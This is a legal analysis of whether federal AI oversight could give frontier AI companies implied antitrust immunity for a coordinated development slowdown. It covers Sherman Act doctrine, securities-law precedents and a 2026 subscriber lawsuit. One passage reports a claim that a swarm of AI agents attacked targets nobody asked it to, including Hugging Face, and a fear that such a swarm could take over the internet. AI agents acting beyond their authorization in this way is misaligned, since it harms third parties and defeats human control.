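# Whether existing federal oversight of AI could support a claim of antitrust immunity

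## What an immunity claim is and why AI companies might raise one

Antitrust immunity exempts conduct from antitrust laws that would otherwise apply to it. In the United States, it usually comes from statutes in which Congress has exempted particular industries or kinds of cooperation. In rare cases, courts also recognize implied immunity, which no statute mentions. They reason that Congress, by putting an agency in charge of a market, must have meant the agency's rules to govern certain conduct there in place of antitrust law.

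The doctrine became relevant to artificial intelligence in 2026. That September, leaders of several companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) publicly backed the idea of slowing down together for safety. Six days later, customers sued four of those companies for conspiracy. Federal agencies already test frontier models, control some exports and review certain models before release, so a company facing such a suit might argue that AI is a regulated field and that the regulation takes precedence over antitrust law.

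### Section 1 and agreements to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Read literally, this would outlaw most commerce, since every contract restrains somebody. The Supreme Court therefore reads it to forbid only unreasonable restraints, and courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

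Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The court looks at the market and the parties' power in it, then weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. These cases are slow and expensive, and defendants win most of them. Some agreements among rivals are so reliably harmful that courts apply the per se rule instead, under which proving the agreement is enough to prove a violation and the court will not consider the reasons for it. Price fixing is the standard example. Another is a naked output limit, meaning one that serves no larger joint product, because rivals who all produce less can charge more without discussing price.

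A joint slowdown in AI looks a lot like an output limit. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a coordinated pause as in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits among rivals outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high."

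*NCAA* is more complicated than that line suggests. The Court went on to apply the rule of reason, because college teams cannot stage a football season without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck down the association's limits on televised games. Defendants in an AI case would similarly look for something useful that frontier companies can offer only by cooperating. A shared testing protocol might qualify, but a bare promise to improve more slowly is harder to defend this way, since each company can plainly build models without the others.

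The comparison with output is also imperfect. During a slowdown, customers could still buy as many subscriptions as they liked, but the product would improve more slowly, which is a loss of quality more than of quantity. Still, rivals compete on quality as well as price, and the government has challenged agreements to suppress competition on quality before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled by consent decree, so no court ruled on whether the per se rule applied.

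The antitrust risk depends largely on how the companies design the arrangement. Felstead analyzes a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and the models meet set safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, Felstead sees little antitrust risk. If the companies sign a formal agreement, they commit to curtailing supply and risk per se treatment. In a halfway version, each company contracts separately with a common auditor that runs the tests and calls the pauses. Felstead finds that more defensible, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

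A pause will hold only if the companies commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and impose some consequence for breaking it. But those same steps give a plaintiff the evidence needed to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Safety is also a difficult justification, even if the companies avoid the per se rule. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not win by showing that it was bad for their trade. Felstead allows that frontier AI may be different in kind, since the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely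 on people outside any transaction, and that a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause triggered by test results. That is possible, but a company's general counsel would be relying on a distinction no court has yet drawn.

### Four ways to answer the claim

A company can deny that there was any agreement. Section 1 covers only joint action, so a company that slows down by its own decision does not violate it, even if its rivals do the same the next day. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs cannot survive a motion to dismiss by alleging parallel conduct alone; they must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible. A company that was obeying a legal command can make much the same argument. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at some capability threshold, compliance would plainly not be a conspiracy.

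A company can admit the agreement and defend it as reasonable. This works only if the court declines to apply the per se rule, and the company must then show benefits that the court will recognize.

A company can point to an express exemption in a statute, as farm cooperatives do when they market their members' crops together. The argument is then about what the statute says and whether the company met its conditions.

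The defendant can also claim implied immunity, the only one of the four answers that could rest entirely on existing federal oversight of AI. It argues that a federal regulatory statute implicitly exempts the conduct from antitrust law, so it need not deny the agreement or show that the agreement did more good than harm. The judge then applies a four-factor test, which includes the agency's legal power over the conduct and its actual use of that power, to decide whether the regulatory scheme and antitrust law are clearly incompatible.

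A company that confuses these answers can end up relying on the wrong facts. Evidence that officials knew of a slowdown and favored it might help to show that the companies had decent motives, which is slightly relevant to reasonableness, but it does not show that Congress gave anyone authority over the slowdown. A company could also have a hopeless immunity claim and still win easily because it never agreed to anything.

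### The statements of September 2026

Talk of a joint slowdown had been building since at least June, when Felstead wrote about an essay from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models. The essay was about recursive self-improvement, the possibility that an AI system could design its own successor. Anthropic said in the essay that it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It saw little point in stopping alone, since that would only change which company was in front.

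Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the idea much further on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

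The essay proposes three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately, without waiting for others. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." In the third, governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei specified that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The second step still raises an antitrust problem because it includes a capability limit, an agreed ceiling on how powerful models may become or how fast they may improve. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support."

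In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press reporter Huamani (2026) quotes the passage that has since drawn the most attention from lawyers. Amodei thought it would help if the US government mediated discussions between the companies "or at least" enabled them. To enable them, the government would not need to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

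According to Huamani, three rivals publicly agreed the day the essay appeared: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework of consistent safety requirements but did not think it needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

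Lehane's brief remark matters because a plaintiff can build a case on weeks of private work among competitors, though the strength of that case depends on what the work was about. Executives who endorse the same essay may only be agreeing that a problem exists. Even companies that work together can compare notes on security incidents or testing methods without agreeing on how fast any of them will improve its AI. SpaceXAI is in a somewhat different position, because Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

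President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, Huamani reports, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, four people who pay for subscriptions to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, is a proposed class action on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, under which the four companies would improve their competing products more slowly. They say their subscriptions are worth less because the products improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They ask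 for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The complaint is unusual in relying on press reports and on what named executives said openly. Conspiracy plaintiffs often have to piece an agreement together from fragments of private communication, but Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in this complaint. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public," treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite a statement that senior employees of several leading laboratories signed in July about the intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

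The plaintiffs accept that any company may decide by itself to slow down for safety. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of private agreement. They give up little by conceding the point on lobbying, because the Supreme Court has held since *Noerr* (1961) that rivals do not violate the Sherman Act by lobbying the government together.

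According to Stan's summary, the plaintiffs answer Amodei's request for a waiver by asserting that nobody has issued a waiver of that kind, that Congress has not passed an exemption, and that no agency required the companies to act as they did. If these assertions are right, they rule out any express exemption and any argument that the companies were only following orders. They do not fully rule out implied immunity, which a defendant can claim without an express exemption from Congress. The defendant does not always have to show compulsion either, since courts have implied immunity where an agency had the power to permit or supervise the conduct and was using it. An answer to implied immunity therefore has to examine what power each federal program gives the government over agreements of this kind.

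As of early December 2026, no defendant was publicly known to have moved to dismiss the case or raised an immunity defense, and no ruling on either had been reported. Filings can go unreported, so confirming this would require checking the docket. The lack of a known immunity defense is little indication of whether defendants will raise one later, because the case is less than three months old and defendants who can plausibly argue that they never agreed to anything would probably argue that first.

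The companies' later conduct mostly fits the other answers better than it fits immunity. At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. In October, AI companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

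By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was proposing a federal law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI progress. He repeatedly calls Anthropic's own steps voluntary and unilateral. The wording of the second step also changed. In September, companies would coordinate on limits, while the November summary has "democratic governments and industry work together to govern the pace of AI." Whatever the reason for the change, a plan that a government runs is easier to defend than one that rivals run among themselves, and a company acting unilaterally does not need immunity.

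### Whether asking for a waiver concedes the point

The plaintiffs emphasize Anthropic's request for a waiver, which suggests that it did not believe existing regulation already protected it. Stan reports that they describe the request, the reply and the confirmation in sequence under the heading of consciousness of antitrust risk. In their account, the companies asked whether the conduct was lawful because they understood it as coordination, and went ahead anyway because they intended it.

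That is fair evidence of the companies' state of mind. A court can admit an executive's public statements against the company, and a jury could draw the inference the plaintiffs want. It could also draw the opposite inference, because careful people ask for permission when the law is unclear. Felstead, writing before any of this happened, argued that uncertainty over antitrust was already discouraging safety work that might well be legal. Amodei's request also covered only "certain kinds" of conversations, and someone who asks for cover for some conversations has not admitted that all of them are unlawful.

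The request does not determine whether immunity exists. Whether a regulatory statute displaces Section 1 is a question of law, which a judge decides by examining what Congress enacted and what the agency has done. A company's belief that it has or lacks immunity does not change the answer, and even a formal admission in a court filing binds a party on facts, not on the meaning of a statute. Altman's remark does not help the defense either. Someone who sees no need to wait for an exemption may think the planned work is lawful without one, but that is a claim about agreement or reasonableness and does not identify any federal program as a source of protection.

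The request could still make the defendants' already difficult claim slightly less persuasive, though it is not a legal argument against immunity. The defendants would be asking a judge to find that Congress had displaced antitrust law without saying so. The judge would know that the head of one defendant, who deals with federal AI programs constantly, had looked at existing federal oversight in September and concluded that the government still needed to act.

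The word "waiver" poses a separate difficulty. Federal enforcers can announce that they do not plan to challenge a particular arrangement, and companies value such assurances. But an assurance governs only what those enforcers do. Subscribers can still sue, and it does not bind state attorneys general either, as Felstead notes. An agency could block private suits like *Buist* only if a statute gave it that power.

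### What immunity is worth

A winning plaintiff in a private antitrust case recovers three times the proven loss, plus attorney's fees. The hypothetical example below uses round numbers to show how quickly these sums grow, not to estimate the damages in *Buist*.

| Step in the hypothetical | Amount |
|---|---|
| 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month for 12 months | $2.4 billion |
| The slowdown makes the service worth 5% less, so the loss is | $120 million |
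| The court trebles the loss | $360 million |

The total depends mostly on the 5% loss, which would also be the hardest number to prove. An economist would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the agreement, and then put a dollar value on the difference. The *Buist* plaintiffs also sued six days after the essay, which leaves very little past harm to measure. With a 1% loss, the trebled figure falls to $72 million, or $216 million if the loss lasts three years.

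Joint and several liability increases each company's exposure. Every member of an antitrust conspiracy is liable for all the damages, including losses on its rivals' sales, and the plaintiffs may collect the full amount from any defendant. If one of four defendants had only a tenth of the subscribers, and its own customers lost $12 million, it could still owe the entire $360 million, 30 times its customers' losses. It could not then make the others pay their share, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that antitrust defendants have no right of contribution from one another.

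This puts pressure on companies to settle early. Courts subtract earlier settlements only after trebling, so if three of the four defendants settle for $20 million each, the last one still faces $300 million. Even a company with a respectable defense may settle to avoid being the one left at trial.

Immunity removes all of this at once. A judge can sometimes rule on it from the pleadings, before the plaintiffs see the defendants' internal messages, which would matter in a case whose plaintiffs so far have only public statements. Immunity also defeats the request for an injunction. A company that sincerely thinks joint pacing is necessary may care more about avoiding an injunction than avoiding damages, since damages would make it pay for a past agreement, while an injunction would forbid the companies to continue it.

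## How to test a claim of implied immunity

A judge ruling on implied immunity compares the Sherman Act with the statute that put an agency in charge of the conduct. Congress enacted both, so the judge starts by assuming that companies must obey both. Lawyers call this the presumption against implied repeal, because a ruling that the regulatory statute displaces antitrust law would in effect repeal part of the Sherman Act.

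The presumption against implied repeal is hard to overcome. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that implied repeal is "not casually to be allowed" and requires a "plain repugnancy" between the two laws. In *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007), the Court asked whether the laws were "clearly incompatible." Regulated companies routinely obey overlapping laws, so overlap alone does not meet this standard.

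Because immunity is a question of law, judges often decide it before trial. In *Gordon*, the Justice Department wanted a trial on the role that fixed commissions played in running a stock exchange. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that immunity depended on whether an antitrust suit would conflict with the power Congress had given the regulator. It said the department had confused that question with a factual one, whether the exchanges needed fixed commissions, which the Court did not have to decide. An AI company would make the same mistake if it tried to prove immunity by showing that a slowdown prevents catastrophes.

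### The steps in order

**The test needs a narrow definition of the conduct.** The *Buist* complaint covers several kinds of conduct. For example, Huamani reports that the July statement by laboratory employees also called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. That part of the statement is lobbying. The conduct to test for immunity is the alleged agreement to improve products more slowly. "Safety cooperation" is too broad a label, because an agency may well supervise some safety work without supervising that agreement.

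A court may need to consider immunity separately for different parts of even a single agreement. Anthropic's essay on recursive self-improvement, which Felstead quotes, says that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." An agency might have power over the test that triggers a pause but not over the private referee who ends it.

A lawyer testing a claim of implied immunity should identify the statute it rests on, because only Congress can displace an act of Congress. An executive order can tell an agency how to use its existing powers, but neither an executive order nor a voluntary accord with the president can repeal part of the Sherman Act. The lawyer should also check whether Congress addressed antitrust directly, as it did when it gave exporters' associations express immunity in the Webb-Pomerene Act and when it preserved antitrust law in the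 Telecommunications Act of 1996. Courts look for implied immunity only when the statute does not address antitrust.

A court may find implied immunity even if the statute has a general clause preserving other legal remedies. The securities statutes contain such clauses, and Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Credit Suisse*, would have allowed the antitrust suit because of them. The majority replied that the Court had rejected that reading in 1975.

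The first step is to find the agency's legal power over the conduct, and the second is to find evidence that the agency has used it. The steps are separate because an agency can have a power it never uses, or take an active interest in conduct over which it has no legal power.

The lawyer should be able to identify a conflict between the agency's oversight and antitrust law. The agency may require, permit or encourage something that an antitrust court might punish. Sometimes the conflict is less direct, because the fear of antitrust suits would deter companies from conduct that the agency wants.

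**Immunity covers only what is necessary for the statute to work.** A company that proves a conflict over one practice gets immunity only for that practice.

The middle steps correspond to four factors that the U.S. Supreme Court drew from its earlier securities cases and applied in *Credit Suisse*:

1. Regulatory authority: the law empowers an agency to supervise the activities in question.
2. Active exercise: there is evidence that the agency uses that power.
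3. Conflict: if both laws applied, they might produce conflicting guidance, requirements, duties, privileges or standards of conduct.
4. Core activity: the conduct lies squarely within the area that the regulatory law seeks to govern.

The Court wrote these factors for securities law and said that whether immunity is implied may vary from statute to statute, so a judge in an AI case would have to adapt them. The presumption against implied immunity extends well beyond finance, and the Court applied it to health planning in *National Gerimedical* (1981). The securities cases are still the best guide to how much regulation is enough for immunity, because they involve the same regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but reach different results.

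### Power over the rules but not over the decision

Harold Silver ran two small securities firms in Dallas. Neither belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, but both relied on private telephone wires to firms that did. The exchange's rules required members to get approval for such wires. In February 1959, after months of temporary approval, the exchange told its members to disconnect Silver. It gave him no warning and repeatedly refused to tell him why. He sued, and one of his firms soon stopped operating.

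In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court called this a group boycott, which would have been illegal per se in an unregulated industry. But the exchange had a reasonable argument for immunity. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to police their members, and the Court agreed that the rules on wires served that duty. The SEC could also make an exchange change its rules. William O. Douglas, who had chaired the SEC before he became a justice, described the plan as letting exchanges regulate themselves while the government held its power in reserve.

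But the SEC had no power to review how an exchange applied its rules in a particular case. It could not have reversed the decision to cut Silver off, or asked whether that decision hurt competition more than investor protection required. An antitrust suit therefore did not interfere with anything the SEC was doing, and the exchange lost. The Court added that implied repeal should go only as far as necessary to make the regulatory statute work.

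The Court said that an exchange would still have some room under the rule of reason to restrain trade in order to carry out its statutory duties. The exchange lost this case because it had given Silver neither reasons nor a hearing, and nothing in the 1934 act justified that failure. A company that fails to prove immunity may therefore still be able to use a regulatory statute to justify its conduct, if the statute gave it duties to carry out.

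The *Silver* opinion relied partly on *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1945). The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railroad rates, but it had no power over the railroads' combination to fix them, so the antitrust case could go ahead. Likewise, power to review each AI company's product does not automatically include power over an agreement between the companies.

### Power over the very practice

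New York stockbrokers had agreed on minimum commissions since 1792. In 1971, Richard Gordon sued on behalf of small investors over the fixed commissions on trades below $500,000 and asked for $1.5 billion in treble damages. The commissions were plain price fixing, but the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the exchanges in *Gordon*.

The case differed from *Silver* because the SEC had specific power over commission rates. In the 1934 act, Congress had listed "the fixing of reasonable rates of commission" among the subjects on which the SEC could rewrite an exchange's rules.

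The SEC had also used the power, although slowly at first. In the early years it let some rate changes pass without comment. In 1958 it began a study that led the New York exchange to reduce some commissions, and in 1963 it published a report on the securities markets that examined how the exchanges set their rates. In 1968 it pressed the exchanges for changes, and they adopted a discount on orders above 1,000 shares. It then opened commissions on the largest orders to competition, first above $500,000 and from 1972 above $300,000. In 1973 it allowed a temporary increase in commissions on smaller orders but warned that fixed commissions had to end after April 1975. It abolished most of them on May 1, 1975, eight weeks before the ruling.

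The U.S. Supreme Court held that this amount of scrutiny and approval had the same effect as a formal order to charge fixed rates. A company can therefore prove active exercise without a formal order, but it needs a record of the agency's decision. The SEC once tried to avoid leaving one. It told a court that it had merely failed to object to the exchange's 1971 rates, a position that would have kept its decision from being reviewed on appeal. A federal appeals court rejected that position, and the SEC later appeared to drop it. Other agencies may also prefer not to take responsibility for what they allow, so a company that relies on an official's silence may find that the agency denies having approved anything.

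Immunity covered the future as well as the past because Congress had let the SEC bring fixed commissions back under certain conditions, and a permanent antitrust injunction would have made that power useless. This was true even though the conflict seemed to be disappearing by the time of the ruling, when SEC policy and antitrust law were both against most fixed commissions.

Three justices wrote or joined separate opinions to limit how broadly the ruling would apply. Douglas emphasized that the SEC's power of review could not justify immunity unless the agency was "actively and aggressively" using that power. Potter Stewart, joined by William Brennan, wrote that the Court had never exempted conduct from the antitrust laws "simply because a federal agency has jurisdiction over the activities" of a defendant.

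The record of agency oversight has to closely match the challenged conduct. In *Thill Securities* (1970), a federal appeals court considered the same exchange's rule against rebates on commissions. It refused to grant immunity without a trial and sent the case back for evidence about the SEC's actual review and the rule's effect on competition. In *Gordon*, which involved a closely related practice that did have the necessary record, the Supreme Court distinguished *Thill* partly because Congress had not listed rebates in the statute and nobody had shown how far the SEC had reviewed the rebate rule.

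### When an agency's silence counts

*United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), usually called *NASD*, concerned the resale of mutual fund shares. Before 1940, "bootleg" dealers bought fund shares cheaply and undersold the funds' official dealers. Congress responded with section 22(f) of the Investment Company Act, which let funds restrict transfers of their shares if they disclosed the restrictions and followed SEC rules. The Justice Department later sued over agreements between funds, underwriters and dealers that limited resale and fixed prices.

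The SEC had never written a rule under section 22(f), and the department argued that an unused power could not conflict with antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Congress had chosen to let the funds act first and have the SEC step in if necessary. For more than three decades the funds had filed and disclosed their restrictions, and the SEC had accepted them. The majority saw that acceptance as "an informed administrative judgment" and the kind of oversight Congress had planned.

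This is the most useful precedent for a company whose regulator has done little, but its facts are hard to match. Congress had authorized the type of restriction, the funds had told the agency about it, and the agency could have stopped it. An agency's silence does not reflect a judgment about an agreement if the agency never heard of it or could not have forbidden it.

The Court also read the statute's wording strictly. Section 22(d) required "dealers" to sell fund shares at the public offering price. The defendants argued that this requirement also protected sales in which a firm acted as a broker, meaning an agent for someone else. The Court refused to extend section 22(d) to those sales because the statute defined "broker" and "dealer" separately. The defendants won under section 22(f) instead.

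### When the agency already forbids the conduct

*Credit Suisse* is the most favorable of these decisions to defendants. Sixty investors sued ten investment banks over several hundred technology share offerings between 1997 and 2000. Banks usually sell new shares in syndicates, groups that jointly estimate demand, set a price and resell the shares. The investors alleged that the banks had agreed to make buyers of popular shares promise to buy more later at higher prices ("laddering"), buy less attractive securities as well ("tying"), or pay excessive commissions. They did not object to the syndicates themselves.

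The SEC could permit, forbid or limit nearly everything the banks did in these offerings. It had written detailed rules on what they could say to investors and had brought cases against banks that broke them. Nobody could seriously dispute that the SEC had this authority and used it, or that share offerings were important to securities regulation, so the case depended on whether antitrust law would conflict with securities law.

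The investors had a good argument that securities law and antitrust law did not conflict. The SEC already disapproved of the practices in the complaint, and the investors saw no reason for a bank to escape antitrust law for conduct that securities law also prohibited. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted for the sake of argument that the SEC would continue to disapprove of the practices, but still found the two bodies of law clearly incompatible.

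In Credit Suisse v. Billing, the Supreme Court found immunity mainly because forbidden conversations are hard to separate from permitted ones. A bank could not ask customers whether they planned to buy more shares immediately after an offering. It could ask how many they might want in three to six months, and the SEC encouraged such questions because the answers helped banks price the shares. The same conversation might therefore be evidence of laddering or of lawful research. Juries across the country would draw the line in different places, and banks afraid of treble damages would avoid conversations that the SEC wanted them to have.

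The Court also saw little need for antitrust suits here. The SEC was enforcing its own rules, injured investors could sue under securities law, and Congress had told the SEC to consider competition when it made rules. The decision is therefore less helpful to a company whose regulator has no such duties. Antitrust suits are needed more when customers would have no other remedy and no official has to consider competition.

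The argument that juries would make mistakes worked in *Credit Suisse* because the SEC had already drawn a detailed line between permitted and forbidden joint conduct. A frontier AI company could make a similar argument. Its discussions with competitors about a dangerous capability might be evidence of responsible testing or of a plan to slow down, and companies might stop talking if juries had to decide which. But unless a regulator has drawn a similar line for AI, the fear of liability is just the ordinary deterrent effect of antitrust law.

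A regulator's support for immunity can also help a defendant. The SEC and the Justice Department disagreed in *Gordon*, over most of *NASD* and in the lower court in *Credit Suisse*. Each time, the SEC supported immunity, the department's antitrust lawyers opposed it, and the Supreme Court reached the SEC's result. The justices did not treat the SEC's view as binding, and in *Gordon* they said courts decide whether immunity applies. Still, a regulator can explain how a lawsuit would disrupt its work, which is evidence of conflict that a defendant would struggle to produce alone.

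### Specific power and pervasive regulation

Most of these rulings rest on a specific power, such as the power over commissions in *Gordon* and section 22(f) in the main part of *NASD*. A lawyer can point to the provision, show that it covers the practice and show how the agency used it. The exchanges in *Gordon* expressly declined to argue that general regulation of their industry gave them immunity.

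The other route is pervasive regulation, meaning supervision so complete that it covers the conduct even without a provision aimed at it. The subtitle of the comment *Securities Regulations and Antitrust Laws* (Israel, Singer and colleagues, 1975) includes both routes: "Active SEC Review or Pervasive Regulatory Scheme Sufficient to Imply Immunity."

The remaining claim in *NASD* shows how much the second route, pervasive regulation, requires. The government alleged that the dealers' association and its members had conspired to prevent a resale market from growing. No provision required or authorized that conspiracy. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless granted immunity, because the SEC decided whether the association could register, had to approve changes to its rules and could order changes itself. The SEC also weighed competition when it supervised the association. The alleged conspiracy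 was meant to encourage the same resale restrictions that the SEC had accepted for nearly 35 years, so immunity still depended on a close connection between the alleged conspiracy and conduct that the SEC had reviewed.

Heavy regulation alone is therefore not enough for immunity. A company can face hundreds of rules unrelated to its agreement and obey all of them as well as the Sherman Act. If it were immune, neither a regulator nor an antitrust court would check the agreement. The Supreme Court refused immunity to a regulated electric utility in *Otter Tail* (1973) and to merging banks in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963). The Court later explained that the bank merger statute did not conflict with antitrust law, and that the federal bank regulator did not continue to oversee the matter.

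Official approval of a deal may not keep a court from intervening. *Antitrust Antidote* (Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, 2026) describes Nexstar's purchase of TEGNA, a rival television company. The Justice Department ended its investigation, and the Federal Communications Commission approved the deal after granting several waivers and obtaining enforceable commitments. But in April 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to keep TEGNA's assets separate until trial. The judge emphasized that the commission does not enforce antitrust law, and pointed to unusual circumstances around the approval, including President Trump's public encouragement. Nexstar has appealed parts of the order. The ruling concerned a merger, not implied immunity, but a company that plans to rely on an official's approval should expect the judge to ask what legal authority the official had to give it.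 In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to treat officials' knowledge of a scheme, or their acquiescence in it, as immunity.

### How far the protection would reach

Suppose Congress lets an agency supervise how AI companies jointly test their models and hold back those that fail, but does not mention antitrust. Four companies then agree to use the same test, to hold back any model that fails until the agency clears it, and to keep their models' yearly improvement below a fixed rate. The agency approves the first two terms after holding hearings and demanding changes, but nobody asks it about the third.

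The companies would have a serious immunity claim for the first two terms, because the agency has used its power over those terms and an antitrust injunction would undo what the agency approved. The third term limits capability even for models that pass the test. The agency has no power over that limit and no record of reviewing it, so the companies would have to defend it under ordinary antitrust law, even if all three terms were in one contract.

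The Supreme Court similarly limited the scope of its ruling in *Credit Suisse*. The government worried that a broad ruling would protect banks even if they openly divided markets. The Court said that market division was much further from the core of underwriting than the conduct at issue, and it expressed no view on whether market division would be immune.

### The checklist

The questions below follow the order of the test. The claim fails if no act of Congress governs the conduct, or if the agency has no power over it. It usually also fails if the agency has rarely used that power, except under a statute like section 22(f), where Congress intended the agency to intervene only when necessary.

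| Question | Document that would answer it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What exactly did the companies agree to do or not do? | The complaint, plus the agreement or messages that set its terms | Testing "AI safety work" in general instead of the particular restraint |
| 2. Which act of Congress governs that conduct, and does it mention antitrust? | The statute, including any clause that preserves other laws | Citing an executive order, a policy paper or a voluntary accord as the source of immunity |
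| 3. Can the agency permit, forbid or supervise this conduct? | The section of the statute that grants the power, and any rule issued under it | Treating power over a company or its product as power over an agreement with its rivals |
| 4. Has the agency used that power over this kind of conduct? | Orders, approval records, hearing transcripts, enforcement cases, or filings that the agency reviewed and accepted | Counting meetings, praise or silence from officials who had nothing to decide |
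| 5. Is the conduct squarely within the area that the statute regulates? | The statute's stated purposes, committee reports, and the agency's rules and studies | Assuming that everything a regulated company does belongs to the regulated area |
| 6. What would go wrong if antitrust law applied as well? | An agency brief, or an agency rule or order set beside the injunction that the plaintiffs want | Proving that the agreement is good for the public instead of showing a conflict between laws |
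| 7. How much immunity does the statute need in order to work? | A term-by-term comparison of the agreement with the agency's approval or rule | Claiming protection for the whole agreement because the agency supervises one part |

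## Checking the powers of the NIST testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that works most directly with frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department laboratory that maintains national measurement standards. CAISI tests models before their developers release them, so a lawyer looking for a federal regulator of frontier AI would probably start there.

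### From safety institute to testing center

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. NIST (2024) described its job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time about regulation in the name of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute's guidelines were already nonbinding, but a defendant arguing that CAISI regulates the industry would still have to explain why the secretary in charge of it promised the opposite. CIO Dive reports that a technology trade group welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing.

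By October 2026 the office had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the documents a court would examine use the older name, CAISI.

The center is small and has had a turbulent year. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on models. Administration officials ordered the pause while they carried out a new executive order, according to a June Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing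 Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the center. Companies may find it harder to refuse a request from the White House, but the move would not add to the powers Congress gave NIST.

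### What Congress lets NIST do

*Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), NIST's general statute in the U.S. Code, authorizes the agency to maintain measurement standards, develop ways to test materials and systems, advise government and industry, and work with companies on voluntary standards. Congress added a separate section on artificial intelligence in 2021. Neither mentions CAISI, which uses the powers Congress gave NIST.

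The AI provision directs NIST to "advance" and "support" standards and guidelines. NIST may fund research on measurement, publish data sets, sign contracts and set up testbeds, controlled environments for finding out how systems fail. It must also maintain a voluntary risk management framework, which may not require the use of a particular technology product. NIST's newer work is similar. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency introduced a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas.

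Neither provision lets NIST block a release, approve an agreement between companies or order a company to submit a model for testing. BIS, the export-control office, has compulsory powers, but they come from other statutes, and NIST does not gain them by being in the same department.

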